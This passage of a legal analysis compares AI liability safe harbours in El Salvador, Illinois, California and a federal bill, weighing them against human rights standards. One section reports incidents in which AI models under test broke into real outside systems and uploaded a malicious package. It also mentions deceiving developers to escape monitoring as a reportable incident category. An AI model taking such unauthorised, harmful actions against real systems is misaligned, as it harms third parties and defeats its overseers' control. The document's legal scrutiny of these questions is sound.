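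Companies can also gain a presumption of compliance by being certified under an international standard. One of the listed standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. This certificate is useful evidence of good management, but it does not show that a particular voice-cloning tool is hard to abuse.

Clause (c) requires companies to "demonstrate" their efforts without specifying who judges those efforts. The most natural reading is that a court decides during the victim's lawsuit, with the burden of proof on the company. This would help victims, who rarely have the company's records. A company might instead argue that registration settles the question, because the rules describe registration as a way to obtain recognition of the safeguards.

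That argument would give too much weight to checks by the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA). ANIA confirms that controls exist but does not carry out a detailed technical review. It cannot demand source code, model weights, raw training data or internal research processes, or order an outside audit of them. When it finds a breach, it normally starts with guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem, and it refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities. It can act faster when danger is clear and imminent.

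Neither the law nor the rules give victims of misuse a way to contest a company's registration. The right to challenge an automated decision helps someone refused a loan by a bank's system, but not someone defrauded by a stranger using a chatbot. A victim could try the administrative courts under general law, but would need to show a legitimate interest. She might not know about the registration until the company used it as a defence.

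### Data protection rules still apply

Article 28 gives the AI law priority over other laws, but "without prejudice" to the laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Article 22 also requires AI developers to follow the data protection law and has ANIA and the State Cybersecurity Agency supervise their use of personal data. CryptoSlate's *El Salvador to focus on open-source AI development with new laws* reported, contrary to Article 28, that the AI law overrides the data protection law if the two conflict.

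The preamble to the data protection law, Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N.° 144* (2024), cites the constitutional rights to honour, privacy and control of one's own image. A sexual deepfake or a cloned voice usually harms these interests. A victim may therefore have a complaint about how a company used her data even when clause (c) blocks her claim over what a third party did with the company's tool. But many frauds do not require the developer to process any of the victim's data.

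### A cloned voice, at home and abroad

A registered company in San Salvador sells a voice-cloning service. A customer copies a young woman's voice from her videos and uses the copy to phone her mother in Santa Ana and ask for $5,000 for an operation. The mother sends the money. The customer then makes obscene recordings in the daughter's voice and sends them to her colleagues.

Both women can sue the customer, and prosecutors can charge him, but neither is likely to achieve much if nobody can identify him. The women can also sue the company. If it had checked that customers had permission to clone a voice and had blocked known abusers, clause (c) would probably defeat their claims. If it had let anyone clone any voice, it would lose the exemption, but the women would still have to prove that its carelessness caused their losses. A firm that offered the tool through its own app could claim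 the same protection as an operator. The daughter could separately complain that the company had used her voice without consent.

If the customer and his victims were in Guatemala, clause (d) would protect the exporting company in a Salvadoran court even if it had taken no precautions against fraud, as long as it met the registration, technical and export conditions. The victims could sue both the customer and the company in Guatemala, because Salvadoran law cannot bar lawsuits in another country's courts. If the company had no assets there, they would need permission from El Salvador's Supreme Court to enforce the judgment against it in El Salvador. The company would cite clause (d) to oppose their request.

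A call from Guatemala to Santa Ana would be harder to classify. The customer would be using the tool abroad, but the victim would be in El Salvador. Since clause (d) depends on where someone uses the technology, the company could try to invoke it against the victim. A court might answer that the tool is also used where the victim hears the voice, or that an online subscription is not an export.

### Investment and open-source software

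The government wants to attract AI companies. Article 2 promises "adequate protections" for businesses that want to operate in El Salvador and states the goal of making the country important in AI innovation. CryptoSlate also reports hopes of creating opportunities for young professionals. A company choosing between countries may prefer one where it knows in advance that liability for someone else's crime will not bankrupt it.

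The argument is stronger for open-source AI, which the law protects from special restrictions. Someone who publishes a model for download usually cannot take it back from a criminal or monitor how the criminal uses it. If every misuse could lead to a lawsuit, universities and volunteers might stop publishing useful models. Clause (c) sensibly protects those who took reasonable precautions before release.

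None of this justifies clause (d). An exporter can take precautions before sale just as easily as a company that sells at home, and a reasonable-efforts condition would hardly drive careful investors away. The law effectively gives foreign victims less protection than Salvadoran ones in return for business that benefits El Salvador.

ANIA's dual role as promoter and supervisor weakens the case further. *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the legislature approved special rules for national AI projects. ANIA chooses which projects qualify, and these can then receive contracts directly under certain conditions. The agency may therefore have to supervise companies whose projects it has promoted.

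### The American Convention

El Salvador ratified the American Convention on Human Rights in 1978 and accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction in 1995, so the court can rule against El Salvador in a way it cannot against the United States. Article 25 guarantees judicial protection "even though" officials may have committed the violation, which implies that it also covers violations by private persons. Article 2 requires states to bring their laws into line with the Convention.

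In a 2021 case about Miskito divers who were injured or killed while fishing for lobster for private companies in Honduras, the Inter-American Court drew on the UN's Guiding Principles to explain the state's duty to regulate companies and provide remedies. The Convention still allows reasonable limits on lawsuits, and clause (c) could meet the Convention's requirements if judges examined the company's precautions for themselves. But if an ANIA registration ended the inquiry, the victim would lose her Article 8 right to a hearing on the main issue.

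Clause (d) is much harder to defend. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the court said that people abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction when activities under its effective control cause them harm. Software exports are a less obvious case than pollution, since a foreign user decides what to do with the product. But in its 2025 opinion on firearms, the court also called for remedies for cross-border harm, and clause (d) denies one even if the exporter was careless.

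Victims do not have to wait for a ruling from the Inter-American Court. In *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), which concerned an amnesty covering the killing of a teacher, the Court held that national judges must check the laws they apply against the Convention and the Court's interpretation of it. The Court later clarified that judges must do this on their own initiative, within their powers and their country's procedures. The principle extends beyond amnesties like those in *Barrios Altos* and *Gelman*, and a Salvadoran judge could use it to read clause (d) narrowly or refuse to apply it. Article 144 of El Salvador's constitution supports this by giving treaties priority over conflicting statutes.

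The Supreme Court's constitutional chamber used such powers in 2016, when it struck down the amnesty for crimes committed during the civil war. But in 2021 the legislature dismissed all five of the chamber's judges and appointed replacements, so a victim now has less reason to expect the chamber to overturn a law the president proposed.

No court is known to have applied Article 19. The Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia's *57-2025 Inconstitucionalidad* (2026) was about recording phone calls, but it discusses AI and the AI law at length because the petitioners had left a chatbot's introductory reply in their text. The judges wrote that companies must respect fundamental rights and that the state cannot delegate its duty to supervise them. A victim could quote these passages, but they do not decide whether either exemption is valid.

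### The six questions

Article 19 can cover serious human rights harms, including harassment, discrimination and death. Victims can sue the person who misused the tool and any developer that cannot demonstrate reasonable efforts. Clause (c) excludes "any" liability, not just civil liability, so a developer that meets its conditions could also invoke it against a regulator or prosecutor. The data protection and cybersecurity laws remain separate routes to accountability.

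A court may be able to order a company to produce evidence that ANIA cannot demand, but victims have no guarantee that anyone will examine the model. The law does not create a compensation fund or require insurance, and its exemptions have no end date. Clause (c) mainly excuses companies that took reasonable care, but clause (d) could excuse reckless ones.

There is little evidence of how the system works in practice. ANIA's first director resigned on 1 July 2026, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *El Salvador* reports that the agency was operating in August but still had no website, which makes it harder for a victim to find out whether a company is registered.

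Clause (c) is compatible with human rights standards if courts decide for themselves whether the company took reasonable care and victims can see the evidence. It restricts victims' remedy if judges defer to registration or a certificate. Clause (b) is compatible with those standards for contained research, but it restricts the remedy of bystanders injured by an experiment. Clause (d) denies foreign victims a remedy in El Salvador, though the developer does not have impunity if a court or prosecutor elsewhere can reach it. A reckless exporter would have impunity in practice if its staff and assets were all in El Salvador and the authorities there applied clause (d) as written. Legislators could prevent this by extending the reasonable efforts condition to exports and letting victims challenge the company's evidence in court.

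## State bills: immunity for catastrophic harm in Illinois and for certified systems in California

El Salvador protects developers from claims over misuse within the country only if they made reasonable efforts to prevent it. Bills in two American states would have protected even careless developers. SB 3444 in Illinois would have given companies immunity for disasters if they published safety documents. In California, an early version of SB 813 offered immunity for injuries caused by any AI system that an approved private body had certified. The Illinois bill stalled in committee in May 2026. California's governor signed SB 813 that September, after legislators removed the immunity.

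### What counted as a disaster in Illinois

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had met certain publication conditions. The bill excuses negligence, the kind of fault that injured people most often try to prove.

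A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also result from either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The shield would therefore apply if a model shut down a hospital network on its own and 100 patients died, even though the victims would have no human attacker to sue. It would not apply if a gang used the model to do this, because people would have directed the attack.

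A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. According to PPC Land (2026), Wired expected this definition to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic. A start-up with a smaller model would get no protection, so the shield favoured the companies best able to pay damages or buy insurance.

The bill does not require all 100 victims to come from a single incident. Suppose a chatbot urged users to kill themselves and 100 did so over three years. Inducing a suicide can be a crime in Illinois, so the developer could argue that the deaths together were a critical harm. A judge might answer that the users' own part in the conversations was meaningful human intervention, or that legislators plainly had sudden disasters in mind. The developer could make the critical-harm argument only because the deaths had reached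 100.

### What a developer had to do

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it "prior to the release" of the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, such as testing, risk thresholds and how the company would monitor deployed models. It had to state whether outsiders would assess the risks, but the developer could answer no. The bill did not require any official to check whether the protocol was adequate.

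The obligation to follow the protocol also ended at release. A company could promise to watch for misuse, cut the monitoring team a month after release and keep its immunity, unless a court considered the cut reckless.

A developer needed neither document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This exemption makes sense for a minor update, but a company that skips the tests can more easily say it foresaw nothing. A court could still reject wilful ignorance because the bill says "reasonably". The company also has to compare the new model with one it did evaluate, so it could not rely on a series of small, untested changes.

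Developers could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, without having to explain the redactions or keep the full versions. A victim trying to prove recklessness would want the unredacted risk assessments most of all.

A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement had to let the agency examine the company's models, help it evaluate them, and allow the government to release information about evaluations of public models. It did not have to require the company to pass, so the company would still qualify if the agency concluded that a model was dangerous.

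Several companies might have met this condition with little extra effort. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions an announcement that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with CAISI, the federal government's AI evaluator. The announcement was later removed from a government website.

This alternative is also carelessly drafted. It treats the developer as having complied with the whole subsection that grants the immunity, including the rule against intentional and reckless harm. A company could therefore argue that a federal agreement excused recklessness too. A court would probably reject that strange result, but legislators should not have left the argument open.

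### Does "liable" mean only civil liability?

PPC Land describes the bill as a shield against civil liability, but the bill's text does not contain the word "civil". Lawyers usually use "liable" for civil cases and "guilty" for criminal ones, so prosecutors could probably still have brought charges. Even if they could not, little would have changed, because most serious crimes require at least recklessness, and a reckless developer would have lost the shield.

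The uncertainty matters more for civil actions by the state. If the Illinois attorney general sued a careless developer for the cost of treating the injured, the company could argue that this suit would also hold it liable for a critical harm, and the bill makes no exception for public authorities.

An Illinois statute cannot block federal prosecutors or claims under federal law. People hurt in Indiana could sue there, and the judge might apply Indiana's law. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would cross state borders, so the shield would have protected developers unevenly and left victims inside Illinois with the weakest claims.

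### Ninety-nine victims and one hundred

Suppose a frontier model acting on its own causes an accident. Its developer was negligent but not reckless, and had published everything the bill required. Each seriously injured person has losses of $2 million.

| Event | Total losses | What the developer owes under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people seriously injured | $198 million | $198 million |
| 100 people seriously injured | $200 million | Nothing |
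| 99 people seriously injured and $999 million in property damage | $1.197 billion | $1.197 billion |
| Nobody injured and $1 billion in property damage | $1 billion | Nothing |

A hundredth victim would save the company $198 million and leave the other 99 unable to recover anything. Because the bill does not define "serious injury", the company's lawyers would argue that the hundredth victim's injury was serious, while the other victims' lawyers would play it down.

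On a literal reading, the immunity covers critical harms but not minor injuries from the same accident. If an accident paralysed 100 people, a bystander with a broken finger could arguably still sue the developer, while the paralysed people could not.

The bill would also have weakened the financial reason to prevent disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accident that seriously injures 1,000 people from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The injuries would cost $2 billion, so on average the safeguard prevents $20 million of harm. A company that must pay for its negligence saves money by installing it. Under SB 3444, the company would save nothing in damages unless leaving the safeguard out was reckless. It might still install the safeguard to protect its reputation. A smaller developer that could never pay $2 billion might ignore the threat of a lawsuit even without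 the bill.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to that last problem. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, proposed it as a better step. SB 3444 did not require insurance or create a compensation fund like those for vaccines and nuclear accidents.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

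The harm from these incidents appears to be far below $1 billion, and there are no reports of mass injuries, so SB 3444 would not have shielded the developers from liability. A company whose systems a model entered could sue for negligence. It might also have a claim under the federal hacking law if it could show the required intent.

A similar accident on a much larger scale would raise questions under almost every part of SB 3444. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Under the bill, the model's recklessness would not count against the developer. It could even help the developer, because the immunity covers autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, including crimes of recklessness. The developer's own fault would be the faulty configuration, which looks more like negligence than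 recklessness. A developer that repeated the mistake after incidents like these became public would have a harder time denying recklessness.

The victims would have two good replies. First, a human tester who honestly believed a target was simulated might not be guilty of hacking it, in which case the damage would not be a critical harm and ordinary law would apply. Second, if the developer had not yet released the model, it could not have published a transparency report "at the time of" release, so it would fail that condition unless it could rely on the waiver or an outside agreement. The bill seems to have been written for models already on the market.

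### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that state laws could work if they led towards a common federal system. A spokesperson, Jamie Radice, told reporters that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither explained why a company should not have to compensate people harmed by its negligence.

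Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). "All" is an exaggeration, since the bill would still have allowed claims for recklessness. But the bill would have shielded Anthropic too, which makes its objection more persuasive than a rival's complaint usually is.

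Two law professors made the same criticism. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that for highly dangerous activities, the law typically holds a company responsible regardless of its state of mind. The Illinois bill would instead have required proof of recklessness, a higher bar than the law sets for holding a careless driver liable. Gabriel Weil, who favours punitive damages for near-disasters, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. He also warned against borrowing the nuclear model without its regulation, since scientists understand how to prevent reactor accidents much better than AI disasters.

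Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 per cent of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group commissioned the poll and was campaigning for a rival bill, and the question he described was broader than SB 3444, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In April Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

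In May OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that Transformer obtained. She said that the company had been silent about that provision and had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the bill did not require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for immunity, so without the safe harbour there would have been almost nothing to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

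SB 3444 never reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, from 27 March to 22 May, and on 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments committee. That committee decides which bills move forward. Legislators could in theory revive the bill before their term ends in January 2027, but by the end of May they had passed a different law.

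### The law Illinois passed

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability", according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill.

The law's main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this requirement as unique among the states. Developers must report a critical safety incident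 within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a first penalty could not exceed 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. The money goes to a state fund, not to victims. New York's similar law also gives individuals no right to sue over violations (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

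SB 315, however, preserves existing legal claims. Section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A victim of a careless developer could still sue for negligence, regardless of how many people the accident hurt. She could also cite the company's own framework as evidence of what it considered reasonable.

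A plaintiff could use the records the Act requires. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The public gets only a redacted version, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Act does not stop a judge from ordering a developer to produce its own copies.

Even if the law had been in force, it would probably not have required reports on break-ins like those of 2026. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can also count, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Both Illinois texts are about disasters, and smaller accidents are still handled through ordinary lawsuits.

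Other Illinois legislators wanted to give victims stronger legal claims. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, testified in favour of a House bill that would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability claims against their providers. According to Munis, an earlier version of SB 315 would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The final law does not include that provision.

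### A certificate in place of a lawsuit

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's *Senate Bill No. 813* (California Legislature, 2025) in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapy, then replaced its contents with an AI proposal on 26 March. The state attorney general would approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to set safety standards, audit AI systems and certify those that met the standards. Certification would be voluntary, and companies that obtained it would receive what Sen. McNerney's office called "certain legal protections".

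If a system was certified when it injured someone, the California bill gave the defendant a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this "near total immunity". Unlike the Illinois bill, the California bill covered even a single injury, excused recklessness, and protected the companies that used a system as well as the one that built it.

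The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. According to the analysis, companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers in certified systems, because ignorance would help them show that they had not intended any harm. Likewise, if the triage system at the stroke patient's hospital had been certified, she could not have sued the hospital or the developer over the system's mistake, even if the developer's own tests had revealed it.

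Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update standards faster. This is a good argument for private standards, but it does not explain the immunity, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out. Courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. If the certifier's standards were strong, a company that met them would usually win anyway, so the defence would mainly help companies when the standards were weak.

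Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and the trade association TechNet thought that companies would have too little influence over the certifiers.

### Who would check the certifier?

The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and so be able to grant the legal immunity it was promoting. It told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. Its interest in the outcome does not prove bad faith, since people who believe in a new institution often want to run it.

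Certifiers would also have competed for customers. If one rejected three in ten systems and another rejected one in twenty, and both certificates gave the same immunity, most developers would choose the second. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval if a certified system caused "significant harm", and losing all its business would be a serious threat. But revocation would come after someone was hurt, and the bill said little about how the attorney general would find out about problems. Certifiers would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not change their plans.

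A certifier under SB 813 would have risked losing its approval and its fees. Unlike the insurers in Trout's proposal, it would not have had to pay for accidents, and the victim would have borne the loss.

### How the immunity disappeared

McNerney agreed to major changes at the committee hearing in April 2025. The new version protected only developers and replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption: a court would assume the developer had taken care until someone produced evidence that it had not. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) still described the bill as "a shield against liability", but the amended bill offered little protection. Someone suing for negligence must prove carelessness anyway, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. In a strict liability claim, where care is no defence,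 the presumption would hardly matter. The amendments also called for rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists a new state commission and certifiers renamed "independent verification organizations", but no protection from lawsuits. TechNet now objected that the system lacked "clear incentives". The objection was fair, because without legal protection a developer's main reasons to volunteer would be customers' trust and government contracts. A June version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), would have had the commission publish separate standards for legal compliance and for advanced safety.

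The final law is much more modest. The Senate approved it 37–0 on 30 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 9 September. It has no commission, and an existing state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire these auditors. If they do, they may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. The developer in the stroke patient's case could tell the jury about its audit, and she could reply that the auditor never tested the system on younger patients. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this. Jurors may give too much weight to an official-sounding audit, but her lawyers could at least challenge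 it.

### The six questions

SB 3444 concerned mass death and injury. It still allowed claims against reckless developers, people who used weapons, and companies that deployed a model carelessly. But if a model acted on its own because of its developer's mistake, victims might have nobody to sue. A disaster of that size would probably lead to a federal investigation, though the bill didn't guarantee one or require reparation.

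The bill's exception for recklessness fits the European case law on criminal responsibility fairly well, but its treatment of negligence does not. The Strasbourg judges usually accept a civil remedy alone when a death is unintentional, and SB 3444 would have removed that remedy against the developer. In *Osman*, they objected to a police defence that ignored how serious the harm was. The Illinois immunity would have been worse in this respect because it would have applied only to sufficiently serious harm.

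Encouraging companies to publish safety plans is a legitimate aim, but SB 315 shows that a state can require them to do so. The immunity was therefore disproportionate, even apart from the UN principle that disclosure cannot exempt offenders from responsibility. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would also grant protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure.

SB 3444 would have denied a remedy to people in Illinois injured in a disaster caused by a developer's negligence. It would have amounted to impunity if courts had also applied it to the attorney general's lawsuits and no federal authority or court in another state could have held the developer accountable for that negligence. SB 315 is compatible with human rights standards because it adds duties and leaves existing claims intact, although its penalties are small relative to the size of the companies it covers.

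The March 2025 version of SB 813 would also have denied a remedy, and to far more people, because it covered everyday injuries and reckless conduct. It would not have created impunity, because it applied only to civil claims, and prosecutors and regulators would have kept their powers. The final version is compatible with human rights standards. How much audits help or hurt injured people will depend on the agency's criteria and on whether developers volunteer for audits that no longer protect them from lawsuits.

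## Bills in Congress: the RISE Act and the override of state AI law

Illinois and California could change only their own law, but Congress can bar a claim in all fifty states. The RISE Act would do this for claims against AI developers whose products professionals use. Other proposals would override state rules on AI. Whether they would also stop injured people from suing usually depends on a sentence or two listing the exceptions. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

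### What the RISE Act offers developers

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced it as *S. 2081* (2025) on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

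A learned professional must have a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using tools. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would normally qualify. The developer would have no immunity if the hospital's triage system sent the stroke patient home without any professional considering its advice, but would probably have immunity if a nurse considered the score and agreed with it.

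The immunity also covers claims by people who are not clients. Suppose an engineer designs a footbridge for a city, relies on an AI product's faulty load calculation, and the bridge collapses under a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not sue the developer, even though she never hired the engineer, because the error happened while the engineer was serving the city.

The word "developer" covers anyone who trains or modifies a product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand. This includes a start-up that rebrands another company's model and a hospital that trains a model further on its own scans. Each apparently has to meet the conditions itself. If the original maker keeps the model's training data secret, a start-up that cannot describe that data might therefore remain open to lawsuits.

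To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them available:

- The model card describes the training data sources, how the developer tested the product, the results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. It must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers.
- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (hidden text the model receives before a user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rated its answers.

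The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

The RISE Act's terms are better than those of the Illinois bill. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The model card requirement is weaker because the industry sets the standard for it. If no company reports how its product performs on dark skin, a card that leaves this out could still qualify.

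The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or use outside professional work. It would mainly protect developers from negligence claims and strict liability for defective products.

The RISE Act defines "error" as false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, and any failure to do something the product was presented as able to do. On its own, the first part protects a developer from claims over foreseeable errors but not unforeseeable ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect. The second part probably extends the protection to most unforeseeable errors, since a diagnostic product that misses a disease has failed at its advertised task.

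### A missed melanoma

A dermatologist photographs a patient's mole, and an AI product rates it harmless. She agrees and sends him home. The mole is a melanoma, and by the time another doctor finds it, the cancer has spread. The product works poorly on dark skin like the patient's. His losses total $2 million, but the dermatologist's malpractice insurance pays at most $1 million per claim, a common limit in the United States.

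Under current law he can sue the dermatologist for malpractice, her clinic as her employer, and the developer for negligence, defective design or inadequate warnings. American courts already give drug makers some protection, because a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. That rule covers only warnings, but the RISE Act would also stop claims that the developer designed or tested its product carelessly.

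Under the bill, his prospects would depend on what the developer and the dermatologist knew:

- If the developer disclosed the weakness and the dermatologist ignored it, he could sue her and the clinic. Her insurer would pay up to its limit, and he would have to seek the rest from her or the clinic.
- If the developer carelessly failed to test on dark skin, and nothing in its documents would have alerted a careful doctor, he might recover nothing. The developer would be immune and the dermatologist would not be at fault.
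- If the developer's own tests revealed the weakness and it left this out of the documentation, it would lose the immunity. He could sue it, and its liability insurer would normally pay, although many policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

If a jury found the dermatologist 30 per cent responsible and the developer 70 per cent, in some states she would owe only her share, $600,000, and the patient would bear the other $1.4 million. In others she would owe the full $2 million, and neither she nor her insurer could recover the developer's part, because the immunity covers any state-law claim over the error. Malpractice insurers would probably charge doctors who use AI more, which would slow the adoption that Lummis wants to encourage.

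The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it discovers the problem on 1 March, a patient misdiagnosed on 20 March cannot rely on the missing update. A patient misdiagnosed in April can, but he must prove that the missing update caused his injury, and the developer could reply that his doctor never read the documentation. Thirty days may be reasonable for rewriting a technical document, but it is a long time to let doctors use a product that misses cancers. A developer that said nothing during those weeks might be reckless. The bill should have required an immediate warning to known users.

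Lummis told NBC News that the bill means licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible" for their advice and decisions. This works well when the professional can check the output, as when a lawyer looks up a case that a chatbot cites. But a dermatologist cannot inspect the images a product was trained on, and if it is usually better than she is at spotting melanomas, overruling it may be the careless choice.

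The bill would take effect on 1 December 2025 and apply to conduct from then on. If Congress passed it unchanged now, it could end claims over injuries that have already happened.

### Protecting people who test AI systems

A safe harbour can also protect people who investigate developers. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. Many companies' terms forbid this, so an outside researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives out bomb instructions risks losing her account or being sued under hacking or copyright law.

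Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to make two promises. The first was not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on privacy and on reporting flaws. The second was not to suspend these researchers' accounts for such work, because a company that didn't sue its critics could still lock them out. Under the second promise, independent bodies would help choose who gets access, and researchers could appeal suspensions.

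Both this proposal and the RISE Act trade protection for information, but the company gives up its own right to sue under the researchers' proposal, while Congress gives up the patient's under the RISE Act. Outside testing can even help a victim, because a report showing that a product misses melanomas on dark skin is evidence of what the developer knew from the day it received the report. Under the RISE Act, the same report could start the 30-day period for updating the documents.

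The main worry about protecting testers is that criminals would pose as researchers. Rules on disclosure and independent screening reduce that risk. A company's promise to protect testers also does not stop a prosecutor from charging someone who steals data.

Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the idea, but adoption remains mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a related request to exempt AI safety research from a federal ban on bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that AI companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing. Congress has not required any company to adopt such a policy, and companies can usually withdraw one they adopted voluntarily.

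### When an override of state law blocks a lawsuit

Preemption can leave injured people's rights untouched or remove them entirely. Congress can override state regulation, such as a statute requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, without blocking a patient's negligence suit. Such suits usually rest on common law, the rules that judges have built up through past cases. But courts sometimes treat a jury's verdict as a form of regulation, since a company that keeps losing lawsuits has to change its product.

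In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" on medical devices that differed from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that "requirement" included duties under negligence and strict liability law. Riegel's widow could not pursue those claims because the FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process. Most AI medical devices reach the market through a lighter process, and the Court has left many such claims open for devices that do.

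A savings clause can preserve the right to sue under state law even when a federal statute displaces state rules. The one in the federal boat safety law preserves liability at common law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man sue an engine maker after an unguarded propeller killed his wife.

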